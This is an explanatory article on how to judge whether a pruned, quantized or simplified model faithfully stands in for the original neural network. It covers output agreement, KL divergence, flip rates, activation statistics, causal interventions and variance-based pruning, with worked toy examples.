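# Criteria for judging whether a reduced model faithfully abstracts a neural network

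## What a reduced model is and what it can be faithful to

A reduced model is a smaller or simpler model that stands in for a trained neural network. People make reduced models for two main reasons. Engineers want a network that uses less memory and runs faster, while interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, want a model small enough to understand. Both groups ask whether the reduced model is "faithful" to the original network, but they do not always mean the same thing by the word, and a model can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another.

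### Units, layers and logits

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, describes it as the part of a layer that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. The sum includes a constant, the unit's bias. A fixed nonlinear function then turns the sum into the unit's activation on that input. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the activations vary from input to input.

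Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, write a network with one hidden layer as two equations:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the input, h the list of hidden activations, σ the nonlinear function, and y the output. Row j of W₁ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j, and column j of W₂ holds its outgoing weights, which multiply its activation in the next layer. If the second layer is the last one, y holds the logits, which are raw scores for each class in a classifier or each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the highest logit gives the network's answer.

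Most of what follows uses a toy network with two inputs, three hidden units and two logits. The outgoing weights are (2, 0) for unit 1, (0, 1) for unit 2 and (1, −2) for unit 3, and the output biases are (0.5, 1). On some input the three activations are 1, 2 and 0.5. The first logit is then 2·1 + 0·2 + 1·0.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 and the second is 0·1 + 1·2 − 2·0.5 + 1 = 2.0, so the network predicts class 1.

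### Making the network smaller

The oldest kind of pruning sets individual weights to zero. Evci explains that the zeros stay in a matrix of the original size, so the computation barely speeds up unless nearly all the weights are zero. Removing whole units makes the matrices smaller.

Deleting unit 3 fixes its activation at zero. In the toy network, the logits become 2.5 and 3.0, and the answer flips to class 2. If the unit had been lowering the second logit by about the same amount on most inputs, deleting it removed that constant effect as well as the variation around it.

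Constant replacement keeps the steady part. Suppose the average activation of unit 3 over a calibration set, a sample of inputs kept for such measurements, is 0.4. Mean replacement sets the unit to 0.4 on every input. Its contribution to the next layer is now a fixed vector, and a fixed vector can go into the bias:

b′ = b + c·w

where c is the constant and w the unit's column of outgoing weights. With the toy numbers, b′ = (0.5, 1) + 0.4·(1, −2) = (0.9, 0.2). Unit 3 now has nothing left to do, so its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing column can all go. The network had 17 weights and biases and now has 12. It is an ordinary network with two hidden units, where a masked network would still carry three and overwrite one of them on every run. Berisha and colleagues point out what the masked version costs: W₁ shrinks, but the multiplication by W₂ stays at full size. The trick is older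 than their paper. Evci called it bias propagation and credited the idea to Léon Bottou, who supervised the thesis.

Affine replacement lets the removed unit vary, as long as it varies as a weighted sum of retained units plus a constant. If unit 3 is roughly 0.1 plus 0.2 times unit 2, it can also be folded into the next layer. Adding 0.2 times unit 3's outgoing column to unit 2's outgoing column gives (0.2, 0.6), and adding 0.1 times unit 3's column to the bias gives (0.6, 0.8).

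| Version of the toy network | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.0 | class 1 |
| Unit 3 deleted | 2.5 | 3.0 | class 2 |
| Unit 3 replaced by 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | class 1 |
| Unit 3 replaced by 0.1 + 0.2 × unit 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | class 1 |

The last row is exact only because of the chosen input. On another input where unit 2 is again 2 but unit 3 is 0.9, the formula would still give 0.5, an error of 0.4. An affine replacement can recover only the part of a unit's behaviour that the retained units predict linearly. *Subspace Node Pruning* (2024) fits that part by least squares and discards only the remainder. *Neuron Merging* (2020) instead works from the weights. It factors a layer's weight matrix into a narrower matrix and a mixing matrix, then multiplies the mixing matrix into the next layer.

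Asiaee (2026), in *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification*, proves that both kinds of folding are exact. For every input, the folded network computes what the full network would compute with the unit's value set to its replacement. Any difference between the reduced model and the original therefore comes from the replacement. The proof requires the next operation to be a weighted sum plus a bias, as it is in the equations above.

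A reduction can also replace a much larger part of the network. Most language models are transformers, which stack many similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small network of the two-equation kind, usually called an MLP. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev and Ali, 2025) replaces a run of blocks with a single linear map, estimated from a small calibration set and then merged into the remaining blocks. The method pruned up to 25% of several large language models and kept about 90% of their performance on open benchmarks, without retraining.

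### The network as a causal model

Researchers use the language of causal models to describe what it would mean for a reduced model to work the way the original does. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. A trained network already fits this definition. Its variables are the input, the activations and the logits, and its mechanisms are the forward computations given by the equations above. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) state this in a heading of *The Hydra Effect*, "the compute graph is the causal graph". The input is set from outside and determines the values of all the other variables.

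An intervention on a variable replaces the variable's mechanism with a constant function and lets the later computation run as before. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the example of a network that computes a logical function of two truth values. On the input (false, true), its first hidden unit has activation −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Setting that unit to 1.34 without changing the input raises the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

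These causal claims are about the network's computation, not the outside world. Imagine a network that predicts rain from street photographs and relies on umbrellas. In the network's causal model, umbrella pixels cause the output "rain". Intervening on an umbrella-sensitive unit shows what produces the prediction, but nothing about the weather. McGrath and colleagues are careful not to claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally. In Asiaee's version, even the correct labels are outside the model and are used only to score performance.

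In ordinary science, an intervention tests a causal structure that nobody knows yet. In a neural network, as *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes, intervening on a unit reveals a link to all the units downstream, which merely reproduces the architecture. Geiger and colleagues concede that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts. This is a fair objection to relying on interventions, but they can still show what the known equations do together. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model with its output on other prompts, the contribution of a later attention layer grew and partly made up for the loss. The architecture permits that effect, but no one would have inferred it by reading the weights. A reduced model's wiring is also known, so the useful test is whether it responds to interventions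 as the original does.

### Two things people call an intervention

The literature uses "intervention" in two senses, which Asiaee distinguishes. The first covers the permanent changes that produce the reduced model. Replacing unit 3 by 0.4 is formally a "hard" intervention, because the new mechanism is a constant, and replacing it by a function of unit 2 is a "soft" one. The second sense covers tests in which the experimenter takes two finished models, sets matching units to the same values during a run, and compares the outputs. Often the values come from a run on a different input, which makes the test an interchange intervention. For simplicity, this section uses "replacement" for the construction and "intervention" for the test.

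The toy network shows why the test can matter. On the ordinary run, the original and the version with 0.4 folded into its biases both give class 1. When unit 2 is set to 2.9 in both, the original's logits are 3.0 and 2.9, still class 1, while the reduced model's are 2.9 and 3.1, class 2. The replacement error is the same as before, 0.1 on one logit and 0.2 on the other, but the intervention has brought the original's logits close enough together for that error to change the class. Asiaee restricts the tests to retained units, because the reduced model has no unit 3 on which to run the matching test.

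### Four claims behind one word

When someone calls a reduced model faithful, the claim may be any of these:

- Same answers: on the inputs in question, both models choose the same class or token.
- Same internal statistics: over a sample of inputs, the activations in the reduced model resemble those in the original.
- Small output error: the logits or probabilities of the two models differ by no more than some stated amount.
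- Same response to interventions: after matching changes to internal units, both models still produce matching results.

All four are in use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call sameness of outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and contrast it with "explanatory faithfulness", which requires the activations at each layer to match closely. This is stricter than requiring similar averages, since two units can have the same mean and spread and still disagree on every input. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts an interpretation as faithful if its output error stays within a set bound across the inputs of a task. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, requires the reduced model to match the original under manipulation of internal variables as well as on ordinary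 inputs.

The definition common in work on circuits is harder to classify. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly carries out one behaviour. Under the usual criterion, stated in *Circuit Condensation* (2026), the circuit is faithful if the model still performs the behaviour after the experimenter replaces the activations outside it. This replacement is an intervention, but in the vocabulary above it builds the reduced model, and the experimenter then checks only that model's behaviour. Such a result supports a claim about outputs but doesn't show how the circuit would respond if someone changed the units inside it.

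Faithfulness, however it is defined, has little value unless the model is also at least somewhat reduced. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* illustrates this with the trivial example that any circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself.

### What compression and interpretability each need

Engineers who compress a network care mainly about its answers. Berisha and colleagues used variance-based pruning, which removes the units whose activations vary least, to cut 55% of the hidden MLP units from the image classifier DeiT-Base. This made the model 36% smaller and 1.44 times as fast. They then trained the remaining weights for ten more passes through the data, with the original network as teacher, to recover lost accuracy. This retraining is fine for compression, but it is a problem for interpretability researchers because it changes the retained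 units, and the retrained network may now compute the original's answers in a different way.

Interpretability researchers use the reduced model as evidence about the original. Geiger and colleagues want to rule out "just-so" stories, explanations that fit a network's behaviour but are unconnected to its internal workings. Matching outputs is not enough to rule these out. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) requires an interpretation to match both the network's behaviour and its internal process, but notes that for complex models the true process is typically unknown. Small size matters here too, though for a different reason than in engineering. According to *Circuit Condensation*, circuits from real models are often too large for anyone to test every subset of their parts.

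Engineers may have more reason to care about a model's internals than their usual tests suggest. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that compression methods are typically tested only on end-task performance, and cites findings that pruning can alter a model's refusals of harmful requests while its standard scores hold steady. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) looked for such hidden damage in GPT-2, a small language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone; the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability to 26 attention heads, the parallel parts that make up attention layers.

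The unpruned model got 94.8% of these sentences right. Removing 30% of its MLP units, chosen by the size of their weights, reduced this to 17.7%, far worse than guessing. All 26 heads remained, but several now pushed the output towards the wrong name. Judged by perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, this model was less damaged (74.6) than one that had lost 30% of its attention heads at random (140.1), but the second model got more of the names right (36.4%).

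The experiment used one random seed, and the paper contradicts itself on whether the units removed had the largest or the smallest weights, so its account of the mechanism is hard to rely on. Both pruned models were also much worse than the original at predicting text, since the original's perplexity was 11.5. A simple accuracy test on the names is enough to catch the failure. The result is good evidence that an average over general text can hide the loss of a particular ability. The 17.7% model is not an example of the harder case, in which a pruned network keeps the original's answers but reaches them in a different way.

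## Agreement in outputs, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest way to compare a reduced model with the original is to run both on the same inputs and look only at their outputs. There are three common criteria for this comparison, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

### Accuracy, agreement and divergence

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer, so it doesn't compare the two models with each other. Agreement is the share of inputs on which both models give the same answer, right or wrong. The flip rate is the share on which their answers differ.

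Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 75 right:

| | Reduced model right | Reduced model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 60 | 15 |
| Original wrong | 15 | 10 |

The models have equal accuracy but disagree on at least 30 questions, and on as many as 40 if they pick different wrong answers to the ten questions that both get wrong. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, use a similar example and prove how far the two criteria can differ. If both models have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can lie anywhere between 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and α. For two models with 60% accuracy, the range is 20% to 60%.

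Poor accuracy doesn't rule out a close relationship between two models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained small and large language models separately on the same ten datasets. The small models' losses could track the large models' losses even on tasks where the small models did no better than chance.

KL divergence compares the probabilities behind the answers. If the original gives answer v the probability p(v) and the reduced model gives it q(v), then

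KL = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over all possible answers, and the reported figure is usually an average over inputs. In the toy network, the original's logits of 3.0 and 2.0 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Replacing unit 3 by 0.4 makes them 0.67 and 0.33, a KL divergence of 0.009. Deleting the unit makes them 0.38 and 0.62, a divergence of 0.26, and the answer flips.

A reduced model can change the original's answer at a small divergence and keep it at a larger one. If the original gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the reduced model swaps them, the answer changes at a divergence of 0.0008. If the leading answer's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.80, the divergence is 0.18 and the answer stays the same.

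### Changed answers at unchanged accuracy

Most counts of changed answers come from work on quantization, which stores a network's weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Quantization removes no units, but it also raises the question of whether the quantized model can stand in for the original. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, an 8-bit one, left nearly all answers unchanged. The same happened when they pruned a 13-billion-parameter model by removing more and more of its last layers. Its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam, hardly changed at first, but the number of flips rose almost in a straight line.

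Any change to a right answer makes it wrong, whereas only one of the three options a wrong answer can change to is right. The gains and losses still roughly cancel because wrong answers change more often. When a model is wrong, its top two options tend to be closer in probability, so a small disturbance can swap them. In a 70-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the average gap between those probabilities was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, and one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 60 right answers out of 100 would lose three of them and change about five of its wrong answers, of which roughly two would become right. About eight answers would change, but the number of right answers would fall by only about one.

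Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, since a lower probability on one token can offset a higher one on another. Dutta and colleagues also found that compressed models with many flips did worse in open-ended dialogue, as judged by GPT-4, which makes the flips harder to dismiss as harmless noise.

Rababah and colleagues' measurements are less usable than their proof. One model's accuracy on science questions falls from 80.8% to 71.0% at 8 bits and stays there down to 4 bits, while another's rises by ten points. This pattern suggests that they scored the original models differently from the quantized ones. They also report a flip rate of 31.8% because both the original and quantized models answered 68.2% of questions correctly, but the remaining 31.8% includes questions that both got wrong. By their figures, correctness changed on about 15% of questions.

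The probabilities can also shift while nearly all the answers stay the same. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) took a model that answers questions about images and quantized it to 4 bits. Only 265 of 9,000 answers changed and accuracy barely moved. But the yes/no scores could still shift towards those the model produces when given an average image instead of the real one. Counting changed answers would not reveal this partial loss of sensitivity to the image.

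Agreement between language models is hard to count when each writes its own response, because after the first different word they are continuing different texts. The usual solution is teacher forcing, in which the original model writes a response and the compressed model predicts each token of it from the original's preceding tokens. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method on 15 prompts and reports agreement above 96% between Qwen3-8B and a copy stored at about 5.7 bits per weight. At 96% agreement, the copy would have chosen a different token at about 20 places in a 500-token response.

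Restarting a model, or changing the software or the batch of inputs it runs with, can flip a few answers even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures the rate of such flips for the small decision model it studies. A compressed model's flip rate is little evidence that compression changed its answers unless it is clearly above such a baseline.

### Reading a divergence as a number of changed answers

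Papers on compression often report KL divergence, and a reader may want to know how many changed answers it implies. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models with their originals. The flip rate stayed close to a different quantity, total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities:

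TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. Part of this connection can be proved. The answer changes only if the probability lost by the old top answer and the probability gained by the new one together cover the gap between them. Neither shift can exceed the total variation, so the total variation must be at least half the gap. In the toy network the gap is 0.46, so the minimum is 0.23. Mean replacement has a total variation of 0.06, which is too small to change the answer, and deletion has one of 0.35, which is large enough to allow a change. The proof gives only this minimum. The near-equality of flip rate and total variation is an empirical finding, and on computer code the ratio fell to about 0.9 for one of the three models tested later.

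If a small perturbation shifts every logit by an amount proportional to ε, the gap between the top two logits also changes in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows with ε². The number of changes in the top prediction therefore grows roughly as the square root of KL divergence, so halving the KL divergence removes only about 30% of them.

Averaging also hides how divergence is spread across tokens. A hundred tokens with a divergence of 0.01 each have the same average as one token with a divergence of 1 and 99 with none, but the second text can contain at most one flip. Almeida Felicio found that solutions to school maths problems resemble the second case, since most of their tokens are nearly certain. KL almost always ranked copies of one model correctly by flip rate when they were compared on the same body of text. Across different models and texts, KL was lower for the copy with more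 flips in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

None of these measures shows how changed answers affect accuracy, so a reduced model can match another on agreement and divergence and still be far worse at the task. Two pruning methods, which both set individual weights to zero but choose them differently, produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on the maths problems. One lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

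### Why accuracy after fine-tuning cannot rank reductions

Many pruning papers report accuracy only after fine-tuning (further training of the pruned network). An experiment in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows the problem with this. Asiaee first trained DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier, for five epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training images in 100 classes. This original network classified 84.62% of 5,000 test images correctly. Asiaee then pruned the hidden MLP units in its last block, keeping 75%, 50% or 25% of them, and trained each pruned network for ten more epochs.

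There were six methods for choosing the units. One estimated logit distortion, one fitted affine replacements, and one fitted constants using the curvature of the loss (how sharply the loss curves as an activation changes). The other three were VBP, selection by weight size, and random selection.

| Method | 75% kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit distortion | 85.16 | 84.78 | 84.88 |
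| Affine replacement | 84.70 | 85.04 | 85.16 |
| Curvature-based constant | 84.66 | 84.66 | 84.96 |
| VBP | 84.50 | 85.00 | 84.70 |
| Weight size | 84.70 | 84.78 | 84.62 |
| Random | 84.68 | 84.82 | 85.30 |

Every result is within 0.7 points of the original, and the best comes from removing three quarters of the units at random. The best and worst results differ by 40 images out of 5,000. Each result comes from a single training run, and sampling error alone is about half a point, so the order of the methods means very little. Asiaee says this too, and treats the experiment as a test of whether the pruned networks can recover.

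Before fine-tuning, the methods differed in accuracy. Affine replacement left only 2.6–4.4%, in a task where guessing gets 1%, and the curvature-based constants left 71.6–76.1%. The other four methods, including random pruning, kept 83.2–84.6%. Ten epochs of training then brought all of them to about the same accuracy. The 85.16% reached after fine-tuning is therefore almost no evidence of how well affine replacement preserved the classifier, which it had nearly destroyed. Random pruning did little damage even before fine-tuning, which suggests that this block had many units to spare. The pruned models still had 5.32 to 5.47 million parameters, so the experiment tested a small reduction.

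Sixteen of the 18 pruned networks were more accurate than the original, but they had trained for ten more epochs, so a fair baseline would be an unpruned network with the same extra training. Higher accuracy is also not evidence of fidelity. A network with 85.30% accuracy must give a different answer from the original on at least 0.68% of the images, and given their accuracies, the two could disagree on as many as 30%.

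A fine-tuned network is still a reduction of the original in the engineer's sense, since it is a smaller network that descends from the original and does the same task. Whether it counts as one for interpretability is less clear, because the retained units have changed too. According to *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026), fine-tuning lets a network "redistribute learning among the remaining parameters", which may give a retained unit a new function. Using the original as teacher, as Berisha and colleagues did, pulls the outputs back towards the original's but does not constrain the units in this way. A fine-tuned network is best treated as a new candidate abstraction, and any claim that its units correspond to the original's needs its own test.

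### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

So far the test inputs have resembled the data used to build the reduced model. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on inputs that differ from that data, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. The model had to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening partner. In a shorter example, a closing bracket that comes right after "( [ ] { }" has to be ")".

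The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each available position, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. In these models the first layer seemed to work out how deeply nested each position was. The second used that depth to find the most recent bracket still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified only this second head, in three ways:

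- Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They computed these from keys and queries on 1,000 training strings, and then kept only the first few of the 32 dimensions.
- Clustering replaced each key and each query by the nearest of a small number of typical vectors, also computed from training strings.
- One-hot attention put all the attention on the best-matching position instead of spreading it. It needed no data.

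With only four dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original on close to 100% of predictions for familiar bracket structures. On structures absent from the training data, the original still made almost no mistakes, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Simplifying the model by clustering left a similar gap. The familiar strings were also much shorter than the unfamiliar ones, so the researchers tested short and long unfamiliar strings separately.

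On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original model was right about 75% of the time. A version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. A version with one-hot attention was faithful to the original on every other test, but did slightly better than it on these deeper strings. A researcher would therefore underestimate how well the original handles new inputs by studying the first version, and overestimate it by studying the second.

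The errors probably arose because the simplified keys and queries kept a coarse feature, whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost some of the finer information. The coarse feature was usually enough for familiar strings. The 1,000 training strings contained no very deep nesting, so any direction that mattered only at greater depth would have looked unimportant. Fitting the simplification on more varied data might close part of the gap, but it would not help with a feature that varies little and is still important for the answer. This is a worry for any method that judges importance by variance.

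The follow-up used four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. The researchers simplified one head at a time and counted agreement only where the original model's prediction was correct. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant. Deeper nesting in Java did not visibly affect agreement, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

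The largest gap was on words that had already appeared in the same function. Reducing a single head to 16 of its 64 dimensions lowered agreement on those words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to copy earlier text, which needs precise matching. In a further test, on translating simple instructions into commands, there was no gap for a verb that had appeared only on its own in training and a small gap for longer sequences.

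These results show that high agreement on familiar inputs doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar ones. They don't show how often agreement drops in large models, because all the models were small and each test simplified only one head. The size of the drop also depended heavily on the task.

Later work has mostly addressed related questions about circuits and mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes a circuit found on one version of a task, tests it on another, and compares it with the circuit found directly on that second version. It also estimates how much the score varies when only the test sample changes. For one version, this variation reached about 122 percentage points because the score divides by the difference in performance between the full model and an empty circuit, which was almost zero. A drop in score on new data can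 therefore be an artefact of how the score is calculated.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the circuit search on shifted image data and measures how many components the old and new circuits share. Its method generally gave more overlap than the baselines, but results for both varied widely on one of the shifted datasets.

Some evidence also suggests that knowing a model's internals can help predict its behaviour on new data. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies the mechanism behind a model's correct answers on familiar inputs. It then predicts success on unfamiliar inputs by checking whether the same mechanism is at work, and tests this on five tasks. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) looks for patterns across hundreds of small models on two tasks, brackets again and forming questions from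 statements. Its setting is synthetic, and it warns that the approach may be harder to apply to large models.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, recommends testing on new inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but the likely shortcuts should not. Such inputs will expose a reduced model that has kept only a shortcut.

### What matching outputs leaves open

If two models agree on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that they disagree on fewer than 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. The bracket experiment shows why it matters that the inputs are drawn in the same way.

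Formal verification can prove a bound on the gap between two models for every input in a given region, rather than only testing a sample. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for GPT-2 with some parts replaced by interpretable components, comparing internal activations rather than answers. The proven bound was modest in an early layer, but it grew so large in later layers that the paper questions whether the replacements still support meaningful interpretation. Adversarial attacks also found larger gaps in the later layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the increase.

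Even if a reduced model matched the network on every possible input, it could compute its outputs differently. For example, two networks could each determine whether exactly one of A and B is true. One could have hidden units for "A or B" and "A and B", and answer "true" when only the "A or B" unit is on. The other could have hidden units for "A without B" and "B without A", and answer "true" when either is on. Their outputs agree on all four possible inputs, but when A and B are both true, both hidden units are on in the first network and off in the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "proxy fidelity problem" for the general difficulty that a simpler stand-in may contain features and circuits that the original does not have.

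People who only want to use the reduced model can argue that none of this matters to them, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) partly supports them. It distinguishes fidelity of predictions from fidelity of internal mechanisms, and holds that a test should require no more access to the original network than the claim does, so a claim about outputs needs only a test of outputs. Dutta and colleagues likewise accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the intended use.

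Some uses require only that the outputs agree. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. If the large model always picks its most probable token, it accepts a drafted token only when the two match. A draft model that computes the same tokens in a different way is just as useful. But the test inputs still have to resemble those the model will receive in use, and nobody can list those in advance for a general-purpose system.

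## Matching activation statistics

Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so some criteria compare their activations instead. These criteria take little compute, often needing only one pass over an unlabeled calibration set, and compression papers use them heavily. Four kinds are common.

| Criterion | What it measures | What it must assume to count as evidence of faithfulness |
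|---|---|---|
| Variance retained | The share of the activations' total variance that the retained units or directions hold | Whatever varies most matters most to later layers |
| Reconstruction error | The average squared gap, input by input, between activations and their replacements | Later layers are equally sensitive to every error of the same size |
| Matched distributions | How far the means and spreads of the activations have moved | A unit with the right range of values also has the right value on each input |
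| Similarity index | How alike two layers' activations are over the same inputs | Later layers use the features that dominate the comparison |

*Beyond topography* (2025) notes that pruning researchers have often taken the variance or entropy of a unit's activations as a sign of the unit's importance.

A layer with two units shows how these criteria can fail. On four inputs, unit A takes the values 10, 10, −10 and −10, and unit B takes 1, −1, 1 and −1. The next layer uses only B and outputs "yes" when B is positive. Unit A holds 99% of the variance (100 out of 101), so a rule based on variance replaces B with its mean, zero. The reconstruction error is only 1% of the total variance, but the network now gives the same output for all four inputs and gets two of them wrong. If B's values were instead −1, 1, −1 and 1, its distribution would match the original's exactly, but all four outputs would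 be wrong. This example is contrived, and its relevance depends on how closely trained networks resemble it.

### Variance-based pruning step by step

VBP, the method of Berisha and colleagues, applies the variance criterion to the hidden MLP units of a trained network. It starts by running the network on sample data and updating two numbers for each unit after every input:

μⱼ = μⱼ₋₁ + (hⱼ − μⱼ₋₁) / j

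Mⱼ = Mⱼ₋₁ + (hⱼ − μⱼ₋₁)(hⱼ − μⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the unit's activation on input j, μⱼ is the running mean, and Mⱼ is the running sum of squared deviations from the mean. After N inputs the variance is M_N / (N − 1), which can be computed without storing the individual activations. For activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean ends at 0.4 and M at 0.08, so the variance is 0.04.

It then ranks the hidden units of all the MLP layers together by variance and removes the chosen percentage with the lowest variance. Some layers can therefore lose many more units than others, and the early layers lost the most. The last step, mean-shift compensation, replaces each removed unit with its mean activation by adding that mean's contribution to the next layer's biases.

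They tested VBP on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the accuracy of DeiT-Base immediately after pruning and after the ten epochs of fine-tuning. It also gives results for choosing units by the size of their weights and by SNIP, which uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the network is to each connection.

| Method | MLP units removed | Accuracy at once | After fine-tuning |
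|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0% | 81.73 | – |
| VBP | 20% | 80.87 | 81.76 |
| VBP | 50% | 66.40 | 80.99 |
| VBP | 55% | 57.58 | 80.67 |
| SNIP | 50% | 53.24 | 80.40 |
| Weight size | 50% | 0.37 | 78.88 |

With 20% of its units removed, the network keeps 99% of its original accuracy without further training. With 55% removed, it keeps about 70% before fine-tuning and 99% after. As in Asiaee's experiment, fine-tuning shrinks the differences between methods, here from tens of points to about two. Accuracy doesn't measure how many of the network's answers changed, even when it is taken before fine-tuning.

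Half of VBP's success comes from the mean shift. When Berisha and colleagues removed the 50% of units with the lowest variance but did not apply the mean shift, accuracy fell to 26.04%, less than half of SNIP's accuracy. With the mean shift but without variance-based selection, accuracy was 55.19%. If the networks pruned by SNIP and by weight size had no mean shift, their low scores are weak evidence that variance is a better criterion for choosing units.

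The results also depend on the network and on where the variance is measured. Ranking units by their variance before the nonlinear function reduced accuracy to 0.43%. DeiT's nonlinear function maps all negative sums to a narrow band just below zero, so a unit's value can vary a lot before the function and hardly at all after it. At a 50% pruning rate, accuracy fell from 72.02% to 39.58% for DeiT-Tiny and from 82.90% to 16.80% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a network of a different design.

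### The argument that variance is optimal

Suppose a constant c replaces a unit with mean μ and variance σ². The expected squared error in its activation is

E[(h − c)²] = σ² + (μ − c)²

No constant does better than the mean, and mean replacement costs exactly the variance. This is true for any distribution of activations.

When several units are removed, their squared errors add up, even if the units are correlated. Removing the units with the lowest variances therefore gives the smallest total error for a given number of removals. In a deep network, this holds exactly only for activations recorded in the original network, because pruning an early layer changes the inputs to all later layers.

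Berisha and colleagues conclude that variance is "the optimal metric in this context". This is correct for activation error, but extending it to the network's behaviour requires assuming that equal activation errors do equal harm. To support that assumption, they offer their accuracy results and the intuition that a unit whose activation rarely deviates from its mean contributes less to the network.

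The premise fails in simple constructed cases. Suppose unit P is 0.4 on half the inputs and 0.8 on the other half, with outgoing weights of 5 to the first logit and −5 to the second. Its variance is only 0.04, but replacing it with its mean of 0.6 shifts the gap between the logits by 2 on every input. Suppose unit Q is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, with outgoing weights of 1 to both logits. Its variance is 1, but it raises both logits equally, so it has no effect on the probabilities. Because P has the lower variance, VBP would remove it and keep Q.

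The two rankings agree under special conditions, such as when the units are uncorrelated and their outgoing weights are equal in size. A unit's scale is also partly arbitrary, since halving a ReLU unit's activations and doubling its outgoing weights changes its variance but not the network's outputs.

A unit that rarely activates but is decisive when it does poses a different problem. Suppose a unit is 5 on one input in a thousand and 0 on all the others. Its variance is about 0.025, so VBP would remove it even before P. On the rare input, mean replacement then sets the unit to 0.005 instead of 5. A calibration set of 1,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such input, in which case the measured variance is zero. Here the variance fairly summarizes the average error, and average accuracy would drop by at most 0.1 points. Removing the unit is a mistake only if someone cares about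 that one input in a thousand, as they would if the unit detected a rare hazard.

### Do trained networks separate variance from importance?

VBP's own results suggest that preserving activation variance does not fully preserve accuracy. In DeiT-Base, the nearly 60% of hidden units with the lowest variance together hold only 10% of the total. Removing the lowest-variance 55% therefore kept more than 90% of the variance, but the network lost 30% of its accuracy.

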